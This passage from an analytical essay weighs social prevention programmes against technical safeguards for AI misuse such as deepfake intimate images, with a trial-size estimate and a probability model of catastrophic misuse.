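Researchers have measured behaviour most directly on sites that distribute models. *Deepfakes on Demand* found almost 35,000 models for imitating real people, most of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. The sites' terms appeared to prohibit sexual images of people without their consent, but the terms had loopholes, were poorly enforced and had little visible effect on what members uploaded.

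Civitai's later ban on models of real people was partly situational, because the company removed files as well as stating a rule. To learn whether a rule changes norms, researchers would need to check whether members report forbidden models, or stop making them even where nobody would remove them.

Developers of the underlying tools also have some influence. GitHub hosts the two deepfake programs that led beginners to MrDeepfakes, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites GitHub's policy on synthetic media. A developer who removed a program's links to the pornography site would stop sending beginners to a community where users treat abuse as normal, though anyone could still use the program.

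### The missing trials

One search of preprints on deepfake intimate images found no controlled trial that measured a social programme's effect on AI misuse. Trials may exist elsewhere or for other kinds of misuse. A lack of trials would not show that social programmes fail, whereas repeated trials did show that Scared Straight failed.

Part of the reason may be cost, since a trial would have to be large. Suppose 6% of students would make such an image, as in the youngest Spanish group, and a good programme would reduce that to 4%. A trial would need about 1,860 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But students in the same school resemble one another, which raises the number needed. With 100 students per school and the correlation of 0.02 used earlier, the trial would need about 11,000 students in total, in 110 schools. That is almost twice as many schools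 as in the New Jersey trial of anti-conflict campaigns.

Researchers could make a trial cheaper by measuring a more common behavior, such as whether students pass on an image or visit an undressing site. They would still need a measure other than students' own reports.

### When the technical barrier is gone

The strongest argument for social prevention is that changing people's motives can reduce misuse even when anyone can run an open-weight model without safeguards. A programme that persuaded a tenth of would-be offenders not to try would reduce their number by 10%, even if every blocked user would switch to an equally good tool. Claire Hammond, a senior British police officer quoted by Desroches and colleagues, similarly says that "taking away the technology is only part of the solution".

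The people a programme persuades are probably those who would have done the least harm. According to DIGIT, one maker of sexual deepfakes posted more than 1,800 videos. A programme that dissuaded a thousand curious people from making one video each would prevent fewer videos than that one person posted.

This reply is most powerful for crimes so serious that a single success would be a disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If *N* people are willing to try and each has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, then

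**chance of at least one success** = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 1,000 people are willing to misuse AI and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one success is almost certain. If a social programme halved their number, the chance would still be 99%. If each person's chance were 0.1%, the same programme would lower the risk from 63% to 39%, which is a large benefit but still leaves considerable danger. The remaining risk would be higher in both cases if the 500 who gave up were the least capable.

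But safeguards face the same problem. In this formula, halving each person's chance of success has nearly the same effect as halving the number of people. A safeguard that stops only beginners does not stop the few capable people, and neither does a school lesson. The reply is therefore an argument against relying on any measure that works only on casual offenders, whether it changes their motives or their opportunities.
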